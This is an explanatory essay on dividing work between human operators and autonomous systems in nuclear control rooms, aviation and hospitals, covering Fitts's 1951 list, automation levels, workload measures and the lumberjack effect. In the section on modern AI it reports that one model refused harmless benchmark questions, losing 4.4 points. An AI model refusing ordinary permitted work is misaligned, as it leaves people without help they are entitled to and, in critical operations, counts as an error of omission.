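# Dividing work between autonomous systems and human operators: performance, trust and acceptance

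## What is divided, and what counts as an objective or a subjective factor

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a system's work people do, which parts machines do and which parts they share. Researchers have studied it since the 1950s (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2015, *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*), and designers of nuclear power plants and other complex systems now treat it as a regular step in design. Organisations that run aircraft, hospitals, railways and ships face the same decision whenever they install a machine that can do something their staff used to do. The decision draws on facts about performance, such as who makes fewer errors, and on the attitudes of the people who will work with the machine, such as whether they trust it enough to leave a task to it.

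Take the control room of a nuclear power plant. A pump that feeds water to the steam generators stops, and several alarms sound within a minute. An operator sits at the control board. A software system connected to the same instruments can work out which fault has occurred, and it can also open and close valves. Between them, operator and system have to get five tasks done. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (2012), in its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, the guide its staff use to judge control-room designs, names them as follows:

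- monitoring: following the plant's pressures, temperatures and water levels
- detection: noticing that one of them has left its normal range
- situation assessment: working out what has failed and what else the failure affects
- response planning: choosing what to do about it
- response implementation: operating the pumps and valves and checking that they respond

Installing the system adds to this list, because someone must now monitor it, notice when it degrades or fails, and take over by hand. The NRC expects designers to count these duties when they assign functions. The operator therefore still has work to do in a plant that automates all five tasks.

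### Functions, tasks and the people who answer for them

A function is a process or activity that a goal requires. A task is a group of activities with a common purpose that a person or machine performs to carry out a function. Functions form a hierarchy. In the NRC's example, the goal of safety requires the function of removing heat from the reactor. One way to remove heat is "feed and bleed", in which cool water goes in while hot fluid leaves through a pressure relief system that depends on a single relief valve. Designers can describe the upper levels of the hierarchy without mentioning people or machines. Allocation begins when they ask who or what will open the valve.

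The system and the operator can share a function. The system might diagnose the fault and wait for the operator's consent before operating the valve, or it might act alone except in situations that the designers have reserved for a person. Designers usually assign functions one at a time, so assignments that each look reasonable can add up to an impossible job. The NRC therefore asks designers to examine the operator's whole role as well as each function.

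Automation is machinery or software that does work a person would otherwise do, including something as simple as a thermostat. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in some range of situations without step-by-step instruction. The fault-handling software in the example is autonomous, at least for the faults its designers foresaw. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system during the work and must act when it fails. As machines take over more of the direct control, operators move towards supervisory control. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) describes this as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants* anticipates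 this shift in the control rooms of older American reactors as they modernise.

A critical organisation is one whose failures can kill people or cut off an essential service.

### Objective factors and how to measure them

An objective factor is a property of the work that an observer can measure without asking anyone's opinion. The simplest is accuracy, which in the pump example is the share of faults that the operator or the system diagnoses correctly. Evaluators also separate errors of omission, where nobody performs a required task, from errors of commission, where somebody does something the situation did not require. The two can have very different consequences.

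Speed, the time from the start of an event to the right response, is sometimes enough to determine the allocation. If an action must follow a pump failure within seconds, the NRC advises that it should probably be automatic, because an operator is unlikely to recognise the failure and respond that quickly.

Consistency is how little results vary when the same situation recurs. An operator who restores the water flow in 60 seconds on each of seven runs has the same average as one who takes 20 seconds on six runs and 300 on the seventh. If the plant can tolerate a delay of no more than two minutes, only the first operator is acceptable.

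*Workload, Situation Awareness, and Teamwork* (NRC, 2015), a guide to measuring all three, finds no agreed definition of workload after fifty years of research. The competing definitions still share the idea that workload is the effort or mental resources a task takes, relative to what the operator has available. A task that loads a novice heavily may therefore hardly load a veteran.

Adding a secondary task, such as reviewing log entries while handling a pump failure, is one way to measure mental workload without asking the operator. If performance on the secondary task falls while the main task holds up, the operator has little capacity to spare. If both fall, the load is higher still. But according to multiple resource theory, people have separate mental capacities for different kinds of processing, such as verbal and spatial, so a spoken secondary task may interfere very little with a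 visual main task. The test can then miss a real rise in load. A secondary task can also disrupt the work under study.

Researchers also measure workload by recording the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, or by tracking variation in heart rate, blinking and pupil size. These physiological signals are continuous, so they can show the minute when workload rose, and an operator's wish to look competent does not distort them. But interpreting them requires trained staff, and wired sensors hamper anyone who has to walk around a control room.

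Braarud and Pignoni (2023) note that both too much and too little workload can harm performance, though they regard overload as the main concern in nuclear control rooms. Supervisors of autonomous vehicles can experience both in one shift. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes long stretches of routine watching, during which attention drifts, followed by a rare hazard that immediately demands full effort. Averaging workload over the whole shift would hide this pattern.

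Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what will probably happen next. To test it, experimenters usually stop a simulation without warning, ask the operator questions such as whether the water level is rising or falling, and compare the answers with the simulator's record. The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory applies this freeze technique to nuclear plants. The NRC reports that the inventory's developers found no significant effect on the main task, but other studies found that such interruptions do disturb the work. Another technique, used almost entirely with air traffic controllers, leaves the displays in view and records how quickly and correctly the controller answers. Evaluators can also infer awareness from performance alone, but this is unreliable because an operator may understand a fault and still press the wrong button.

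Recovery after failure is the ability of the operator and machine together to regain control of the work when one of them goes wrong. Evaluators measure it by staging a failure. They might have the software report the wrong fault, then record how long the operator takes to notice and to take control, and how far the plant drifts from safe conditions in the meantime. The software's accuracy in normal operation cannot replace this test because it is measured when no recovery is needed.

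### Subjective factors

A subjective factor is a judgement or feeling of the people involved, and four of them recur in research on dividing work:

- Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, a definition close to the one that Joe and colleagues take from the researchers Lee and See.
- Self-confidence is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system.
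- Acceptance is willingness to have the system in one's work and to go on using it.
- Felt workload is how demanding the work seems to the person doing it.

Subjective factors such as trust are facts too, since an operator either trusts the software or does not, and a questionnaire can record the answer. They are called subjective because they describe the operator. A trust score measures how much the operator trusts the software, which may deserve more or less trust than it gets.

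It is debatable how early such judgements should enter the decision. Joe and colleagues describe an influential method from 1983 that considers workers' preferences only when a person and a machine would perform about equally well. They object that most methods still neglect trust and other social influences, even though these affect how well people perform. If they are right, a designer who ignores trust may also mispredict performance.

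### Where the border blurs

Workload sits on both sides of the line. The best-known measure of felt workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that operators fill in during a task or straight after it. They rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, explains how the ratings become one score. The operator looks at every possible pair of the six, fifteen pairs in all, and picks the member of each pair that matters more to their own idea of workload. The number of times an item wins is its weight *w*, from 0 to 5. With *r* for the rating of each item, the overall score is

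W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose two operators both rate mental demand at 80 out of 100. One chooses mental demand in all five of its comparisons with other factors, so it adds about 27 points to that operator's total. The other chooses it in only one, so it adds about 5. The score therefore reflects each person's own notion of workload as well as the task, and Hart reports that this weighting reduced the variation between raters. Many researchers skip the weights and average the ratings. In 29 studies that compared the two versions, the unweighted one was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive.

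Subjective workload ratings often disagree with objective measures. Hart surveyed 550 studies and found that ratings may or may not change with performance. An operator can handle a hard fault well and still be exhausted by it. People can rate hours of watching a quiet screen as very hard work because it is boring, even though the task looks undemanding. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, by Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, starts from the failure of subjective scales to converge with physiological and performance measures. The NRC suggests that a new workload measure should correlate at 0.5 or higher with existing ones, yet it also reports that workload measures often correlate weakly and inconsistently with one another.

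Some of the disagreement comes from error in the ratings. Operators may understate their workload to seem competent, or judge a whole hour by its last ten minutes. But rating error cannot explain all of it, because physiological and secondary-task measures also miss some things, and the measures probably do not all measure the same thing. Operators' errors and response times show whether the work got done. The rating gives some idea of how taxing it was for the person, which matters to an organisation that needs that person to work again the next day. A designer who reports that a new system "reduces workload" should therefore name the measure.

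Situation awareness can also be either an objective or a subjective factor. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique asks operators to rate their own awareness, and the 2026 study of vehicle monitoring pairs it with the NASA-TLX, so both of the study's measures are self-reports. Self-rating is riskier for situation awareness than for workload, because an operator who has overlooked a stuck valve does not know that anything is missing and may honestly report full awareness.

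Performance scores can contain opinion. In NUREG/IA-0137, a study of control-room staffing that the NRC published, eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland worked through simulated events, four in a conventional plant setting and four in an advanced one. The measures of "objective performance" included ratings of how well the crews did. A trained observer's rating is better evidence of performance than the crew's own view of itself, but it is still a judgement. It can be called objective only to the extent that different observers watching the same crew give the same marks.

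### Why critical organisations are a special case

Serious failures in these organisations are rare, which makes it harder to choose between a person and a machine. If a system meets *n* independent demands without failing, a standard statistical rule lets us conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 emergencies, the software in the example would need to handle some 30,000 emergencies without failing, under realistic conditions, which is more than any plant will ever have. Designers therefore have to rely on simulators, engineering analysis and the judgement of experienced people, so opinion enters the decision even where everyone would prefer to count failures.

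The operators are trained experts, and in a nuclear control room they hold licences. Results from students in a laboratory may not carry over to them, because practice makes some tasks nearly automatic and frees attention for others. The NRC therefore wants complete control-room designs to be tested with people like the plant's real operators, such as licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers. Such people are scarce, which is one reason studies like the Loviisa one use only a handful of crews. Operators' expertise also gives their opinions some weight as evidence. A veteran's distrust of a diagnosis may come from prejudice or from a fault that the software's designers never considered.

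Operators also work in crews. If one steps away from the board to check a panel at the back of the room, a colleague covers the controls, and crew members routinely check one another's readings. A machine that takes over one person's task can remove a check that nobody had listed as a function. Crews also make situation awareness harder to measure. Researchers disagree about whether to combine the members' scores or take the lowest. There is a good argument for taking the lowest, since one badly mistaken member may be enough to make the whole crew fail.

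Finally, operators and managers must answer for the result. After an accident, investigators will ask them why they left a decision to the software or overrode it, and they may be legally responsible for either choice. An operator who expects those questions has good reason to look beyond the software's average accuracy and consider, for example, whether it shows the grounds for a diagnosis and whether there is still time to stop it.

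## Giving each task to whoever does it better

The oldest rule for allocating functions is to assign each one to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. In the control room with the failed pump, a designer would give the operator and the software the same faults to diagnose, measure their errors and response times, and assign diagnosis to the better performer. The designer would decide in the same way who monitors the plant, who plans the response and who works the valves. The comparison includes only objective factors. Designers still use the rule widely, although researchers have criticized it for more than sixty years.

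### The list of 1951

The best-known version of the comparison comes from air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning a new control system, paid for a group of ten psychologists to work out what research on human operators it would need. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, described four kinds of system that might result:

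- fully automatic control, with people needed only to produce and maintain the equipment
- automatic control that a person monitors, ready to take over in an emergency
- semi-automatic control, in which people routinely perform certain critical functions
- control by people, who have better machines to analyse, transmit and display data

To help the board choose, the group listed eleven abilities and judged whether people or the machines of the day were better at each.

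| Ability | Better in 1951 | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | People | The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night |
| Perceiving patterns | People | Drivers know their own car from any angle and in any light |
| Improvising | People | A machine tries only the kinds of solution its designer planned |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | People | People can recall a useful fact years later |
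| Reasoning inductively | People | No machine had drawn a new principle from a mass of data |
| Exercising judgement | People | A veteran controller can handle an emergency unlike any before it |
| Responding fast, with smooth and precise force | Machines | Disoriented pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start correcting the aircraft by instruments |
| Doing repetitive, routine work | Machines | Machines make fewer errors and do not get bored |
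| Storing information briefly, then erasing it | Machines | People find it hard to clear one job from their minds before the next |
| Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Machines | A machine can check every deduction from the rules it holds |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | A person can attend properly to only one hard problem at a time |

Fitts and colleagues presented their list cautiously, calling some of their answers little better than informed opinion and warning that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. They also distrusted automatic control monitored by a human, because people with little to do become bored and inattentive. For safety, they preferred to have equipment monitor the controllers and prevent them from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long divided the work in a similar way, with people keeping the trains moving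 and mainly automatic equipment guarding against collisions.

### From a list to a rule

A list of human and machine abilities justifies giving each task to whoever does it better only if four assumptions also hold. Designers must be able to separate the work into tasks and to score person and machine on each task by the same measure. The scores must stay accurate while the system runs, and moving a task from one to the other must not change performance on the remaining tasks.

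If all four hold, the arithmetic is simple. Let *h* be the person's score on a task and *m* the machine's, on a scale where the scores for different tasks can be added. For *n* tasks, the best total anyone can reach is

P = max(h₁, m₁) + max(h₂, m₂) + … + max(hₙ, mₙ)

and the designer reaches it by picking the higher score every time. When a premise fails, the sum no longer describes the system, and picking the winner of each contest can produce a worse result than some other division.

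Testing tasks separately can mislead when one depends on another. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes an Airbus that lost thrust over New York in 2009. The captain judged that the Hudson River was a better place to land than a nearby airport, while the flight-control system was designed to trim the aircraft and work out the ideal glide speed, which pilots find hard to hold. A designer can list "choose a landing place" and "hold the glide" as two tasks and test each alone, but neither test would measure the landing, because the success of the captain's choice depended on the glide that followed.

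By the early 1960s critics were objecting that people and machines are complementary and cannot be compared at all. Machines are consistent but inflexible and people are flexible but inconsistent, so each supplies something the other lacks, which a contest between them ignores. They also argued that comparison would end up removing people from every task it covered. To compare people and machines on a task, an engineer must describe it exactly, but someone can then build a machine to fit that description, and the machine will eventually outperform the person. Defenders of the list could reply that it reserved for people the very abilities, such as judgement, that nobody knew how to describe exactly.

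Machine learning has weakened both the paradox and the reply. Engineers can now train a model on examples of a task without being able to state how people do it, so machines can compete at judgement too. The claim that the two are incomparable is also too strong, because evaluators can count the misdiagnoses a model and an operator make on the same set of faults. The critics are right in the narrower sense that an error count omits whatever each party does to help the other work.

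### When the better performer changes

The comparison between human and machine also has to hold under different workloads, because the result often depends on how busy the system is. Fitts and colleagues described automatic telephone exchanges that had broken down completely when a disaster caused a surge of calls. Informed observers believed that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. The group therefore recommended testing systems until they break down, since a system that performs slightly better under a light load may fail under a load that the alternative can handle. Load can also favour the machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites an experiment in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator.

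Whether a machine or a person does a task better also depends on the quality of the information. An autopilot can keep an aircraft level for hours far better than a pilot can, provided its instruments are right. On Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, ice in the sensors caused false airspeed readings, and the pilots had not built up the knowledge they needed to cope. Cummings therefore sorts work by the kind of behaviour it requires and by how uncertain the situation is. Machines are suited to practised physical skills and fixed procedures while sensors are reliable and surprises are few. People are suited to reasoning about unfamiliar problems, especially if they have dealt with many different failures. On this view, whether the autopilot or the pilot should keep the aircraft level can change during a flight.

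### What happens to the work that remains

The premise that moving one task leaves the others unchanged causes the most trouble when it fails. Bainbridge examined industrial plants in which a machine has taken over routine control, while an operator watches it and steps in when conditions become abnormal. Losing the routine work makes both of these tasks harder for the operator.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automatic system may handle the plant like a novice, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must take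 over in an emergency does not have time to do this.

Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Managers may require the operator to keep a log, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by correcting for its effects until it can no longer do so. And if the organisation installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen.

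Bainbridge argues mostly from known facts about skill and attention and offers few measurements of how much worse operators become. The size of the loss matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a plant suffers a serious upset in two of every 100 shifts when a person controls it, and in one of every 100 when a machine does. In daily practice the person recovers from 95 per cent of upsets, which leaves 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 unrecovered upsets per 100 shifts. If lack of practice cuts recovery to 85 per cent, the automated plant has 1 × 0.15 = 0.15. The machine causes half as many upsets, yet the plant ends up with half as many disasters again. In general, with *u* for the rate of upsets and *r* for the share from which the operator recovers, automation makes the plant safer only if

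u(machine) × (1 − r(machine)) < u(person) × (1 − r(person))

In the example, the two arrangements perform equally well if the out-of-practice operator still recovers from 90 per cent of upsets. Comparing performance in routine control alone would measure both values of *u* but neither value of *r*.

Operators can keep up their skill by briefly controlling the plant by hand in each shift or by practising on a simulator. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need an operator, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the idea to the discipline of human factors and ask whether its standard remedies, including training, can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

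New equipment can affect people who don't use it. Fitts and colleagues found that new boards for tracking flights in American control centres kept assistants from seeing what the controller was doing, so they could no longer learn the job by watching. The authorities faced the prospect of opening special schools to train controllers. Cummings describes a case in which consistency, considered an advantage of machines in 1951, caused problems for human drivers. Driverless mining trucks followed their routes so exactly that they wore ruts in the road, which the drivers found hard to cross. Engineers had to program some variation into the trucks.

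Dekker and Woods (2002) conclude from effects of this kind that refining the lists is pointless. Because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of who does what. That is a good question to ask about any design, but someone must still decide who does what, including whether the software may open the relief valve by itself.

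Roth, Sushereba and Militello propose a more workable method. Designers first analyse what the work demands, then sketch several ways of dividing it and examine how the people and machines would depend on one another in routine and unexpected conditions. They then compare whole arrangements, including the operator's ability to recover from a failure, rather than comparing human and machine on each task.

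### Why the list has lasted

The list has outlasted most of the methods that researchers designed to replace it. Its defenders treat it as a theory of which work people hand over to machines, and it does well by that standard. It is short and easy to understand, and it covers both physical and mental work. It also fits what happened in aircraft and process plants, where computers took over calculation and steady control while people kept diagnosis and planning. More detailed models, such as those that calculate an operator's workload from moment to moment, tend to apply only to the narrow situations they were built for.

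The defenders also point out that in 1951 Fitts and colleagues foresaw much of the later criticism of their work. The psychologists warned that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose their manual skill, and that a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot step in sensibly.

This is fair as history, but it is a weaker defence of the rule, because a theory can correctly describe what engineers have automated without showing that they were right to automate it. In 1962, Fitts himself dismissed the list as trivial and rather misleading.

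### Mandatory, economic and leftover allocation

Designers assign many tasks without comparing how well people and machines perform them. Under mandatory allocation, a requirement determines the choice. The need for speed can require automation, as in the NRC's advice on responses needed within seconds. Bainbridge adds that a reliable automatic response to such fast failures is necessary whatever it costs, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. A requirement can also reserve a task for a person, because a regulator insists on it or because the public will not accept a dangerous system with no human in it.

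Economic allocation assigns tasks by cost. A machine might do a job better than a person and still not be worth buying, for example when a plant starts up only once a year. Fitts and colleagues supposed that any fixed budget probably has one most efficient combination of people and machines. The calculation is easy to get wrong because the savings in wages are obvious immediately, while the cost of maintaining a standby operator's skills is not.

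Leftover allocation means automating everything that engineers can automate and giving people the rest. It is common in practice, though few designers would defend it as a principle. According to Cummings, the predominant view among engineers is to automate as much as possible, and many control engineers regard the human as a mere disturbance in the system. Bainbridge points out that designers who try to eliminate operators because they think them unreliable still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and designers have often given little thought to the displays or training that would support them.

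A single control room can contain all of these. The reactor's emergency shutdown is automatic because it has to be. A rarely used valve still has a hand wheel because a motor would cost too much. Leftover allocation gives the operator the faults that the software cannot diagnose, which are likely to be the strangest ones, and nobody has asked whether the operator would be good at diagnosing them.

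### The list after modern AI

AI can now do much of what the list reserved for people. Models recognise patterns, retrieve relevant facts from enormous stores and draw general rules from data. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Under the old rule, results like these would move many tasks to the machine. But the paper also shows why a high score is not enough. It sets out to measure how often the same kind of model fails at things people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that are not steaming.

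Their test has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family consists of an original question, which at least three out of four people had answered correctly, and three close variants. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times, without tools such as web search. They calculated single-try accuracy, the chance that one answer is right, and consistency, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83 per cent but a consistency of 33 per cent, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers are free of error. The strictest score requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, sixteen in all.

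OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try and scored 92.4 per cent on the strict measure, which required it to be right every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 and 63.0 per cent. The two models were less than seven points apart in average accuracy but 29 points apart on the strict measure. Refusals to answer these harmless questions accounted for 4.4 points of Claude's shortfall, and in a control room a refusal would be an error of omission.

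These figures do not predict how often a model would fail in a power plant. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so everyday failure rates should be lower. The figures also do not show that people are more consistent than models. Individuals answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody tested whether the same person would be right sixteen times in a row. Even sixteen correct answers in a row would be weak evidence for a critical task, since the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in six.

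The pattern of the errors is more useful to a designer than their number. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of being right at least once in four tries was 97.9 per cent, hardly above its single-try accuracy. It nearly always repeated its mistakes, so asking it again would not have exposed them. A second model may not help much either, because models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions. In one problem family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. Crew members can catch one another's errors because they do not all make the same mistake at the same moment, but designers cannot assume that two models offer that protection. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a problem and missed the changed detail. An operator would worry about the same error in a fault that resembles a textbook case.

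Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. Unlike the models, people were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on the mathematical and logical ones. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

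Software may do some visual tasks better than people. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine scattered visual cues into a whole, using twelve families of tasks. On one family the best model scored 88 per cent against a human average of 71. On another, people scored 89 per cent and the best model 18. Only seven people took part, and newer models may do better, but chance alone is unlikely to explain differences that large. "Perceiving patterns" was a single line in 1951, but it now covers some tasks that suit people and others that suit software. A designer would have to test the particular job, such as reading a gauge through a camera, many times and with small changes in the lighting and the angle. If the software can get the pressure directly from the sensor, it doesn't need to read the gauge.

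## How far to automate each stage of a task

Designers have to decide how much of each stage of a task to leave to the machine. A hospital, for example, can let software monitor a patient's blood pressure but not give drugs. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does, counting both the stages it handles and how independently it acts at each.

A higher degree of automation usually improves performance while the automation is working. Its effect when the automation fails is less certain. An operator who has handed over more of the task may be less ready to take it back. Laboratory experiments have shown this problem, but researchers disagree about whether it also affects trained professionals.

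### Levels and stages

In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank set out a scale of ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts without involving people at all.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts |
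| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses one and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, then acts |
| 5 | Recommends one and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces an action and takes it after a set time | Can veto it within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if someone asks | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its program judges a report necessary | May never learn of it |
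| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to anyone | Nothing |

If the operator doesn't respond, a level 5 system waits, while a level 6 system goes ahead. A level 6 drug pump, for example, would start the drug even if the nurse had to leave the room before responding.

The scale of automation levels covers deciding and acting, so it fits poorly when software only gathers or interprets information. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation.

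| Stage | The work | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Following pulse, blood pressure and fluid loss | A monitor displays every reading | Software picks out the readings that matter and hides the rest |
| Analysing it | Working out whether the patient is bleeding, infected or over-sedated | Software plots the trends side by side | Software names the probable cause |
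| Choosing an action | Deciding between fluids, a drug and another operation | Software lists the treatments | Software selects one treatment and its dose |
| Carrying it out | Giving the treatment | A nurse sets the pump, which holds the rate steady | The pump starts by itself and adjusts the rate to the blood pressure |

The level of automation can differ widely from stage to stage. The hospital could automate the diagnosis fully and leave the treatment to a doctor, or have a doctor make the diagnosis and let software work out the dose. The NRC's five control-room tasks fit the same scheme, with monitoring and detection at the first stage and situation assessment at the second.

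The stages of a task do not always happen in order. A doctor may give fluid to a patient with low blood pressure partly to see whether the pressure recovers, which would suggest that fluid loss was the cause. Giving the fluid belongs to the last stage but also provides information for the first, so automating the fluid pump also changes how the doctor makes the diagnosis.

### Criteria for choosing a level

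Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage and then examines how it affects the people involved, chiefly their mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Complacency here means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. If the results are bad on any of the four, the designer tries a different level.

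An arrangement that passes must then meet secondary criteria, including the automation's reliability, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the automation fits in with other systems. For the surgical patient, these criteria would probably allow a high level of automation in plotting trends, since a nurse can notice a bad plot by looking at the patient. They would count against a pump that starts a powerful drug by itself, because a wrong dose can do harm before anyone arrives.

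Some simple arithmetic shows what the designer needs to know. Suppose that raising the level brings an extra benefit *b* each time the automation works and an extra loss *c* each time it fails, and that it fails in a share *p* of cases. The higher level pays on average if

(1 − p) × b > p × c

If automation fails once in 1,000 uses, a higher level is worthwhile as long as the extra loss from a failure is less than 999 times the extra benefit from a success. Very reliable automation therefore looks attractive even if its failures are bad. In a critical organisation, though, *c* may include a death, and few designers would offset a death against minutes saved. Designers would also need to know whether *c* grows as the level rises, which is the question behind the long dispute over degrees of automation.

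### The lumberjack effect

Bainbridge described operators who were out of practice and had only a quiet display to watch. Such operators lose track of the process, notice trouble late and take over badly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The question here is whether the problem grows with the degree of automation.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. Under the predicted lumberjack effect, or routine-failure trade-off, a higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but also lowers situation awareness and worsens performance when it fails.

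Accident records make the prediction plausible. Gawron collected 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and in 58 per cent of them the crew was out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. But the collection leaves out flights on which a high degree of automation helped crews avoid accidents and incidents, so it cannot show whether a lower degree would have been safer overall.

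In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) rely for experimental evidence on a meta-analysis that three of them published with another researcher in 2014. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysts ranked manual work 0 and the automated systems in each experiment from 1 upwards. A system ranked higher if it had a higher level of automation at the same stage, automated a later stage, or did both. These rules cannot rank a system that automates a later stage at a lower level, but none of the experiments included such a comparison.

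Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysts ranked the results as well. If two systems differed significantly, the better one got the higher rank; otherwise they tied. The meta-analysts then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order. With the usual correction for ties in the results,

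τ = (C − D) / √(N × (N − T))

Here *N* is the number of pairs of systems, *C* the number that both rankings put in the same order, *D* the number they put in opposite orders and *T* the number that tie on the result. Suppose an experiment compares three systems and performance is significantly better only with the most automated one. Of the three pairs, two agree and one ties, so τ = 2/√6, or about 0.82.

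Averaging over the experiments gave these figures:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Manual performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | .291 | .042 |
| Felt workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

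All of these run in the predicted direction, and all except felt workload were significant at the 5 per cent level. The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. The tests were one-tailed, so they counted only a difference in the predicted direction as evidence. A two-tailed test would double the p-values, and only the improvement in routine performance would then be significant. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. An experiment in which failure delayed operators by two seconds and one in which it delayed them by two minutes can both score −1. So *c* in the inequality above seems to grow with the degree of automation, but these figures don't show by how much.

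The meta-analysts separately examined six experiments in which the more automated system chose an action instead of only analysing information. In these, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to .68, and the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown fell to −.90. They concluded that the critical boundary lies between analysing information and choosing an action. Their explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep the understanding of the situation they need when the machine stops.

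The evidence is weaker than the figure of −.90 suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown. Both came from the same research group, which included two of the meta-analysts. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis with a good psychological explanation, but it needs to be tested in more experiments.

Earlier researchers had recommended intermediate levels of automation as the best compromise. The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. It replaced the earlier advice with a more specific recommendation that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if taking over by hand matters.

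An experiment on releasing weapons from an aircraft supports similar advice, but on the grounds of task performance. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compares manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to fire. Tracking errors were highest under manual control, and responses on a separate monitoring task were faster with partial than with full automation.

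### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four separately in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and found no clear pattern. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved in one experiment, worsened in another and did not change reliably in two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found an effect. Only one, with air traffic controllers, tested manual performance after the automation failed, and it found no significant change.

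Four experiments are too few to show that professionals are immune, and little of the evidence came from people like those who run power plants. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested the predictions on licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the plant's behaviour.

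Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system, software that guides a crew through a procedure and, at higher degrees of automation, carries out steps itself. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, including a manual one, and faced a different version of the scenario each time.

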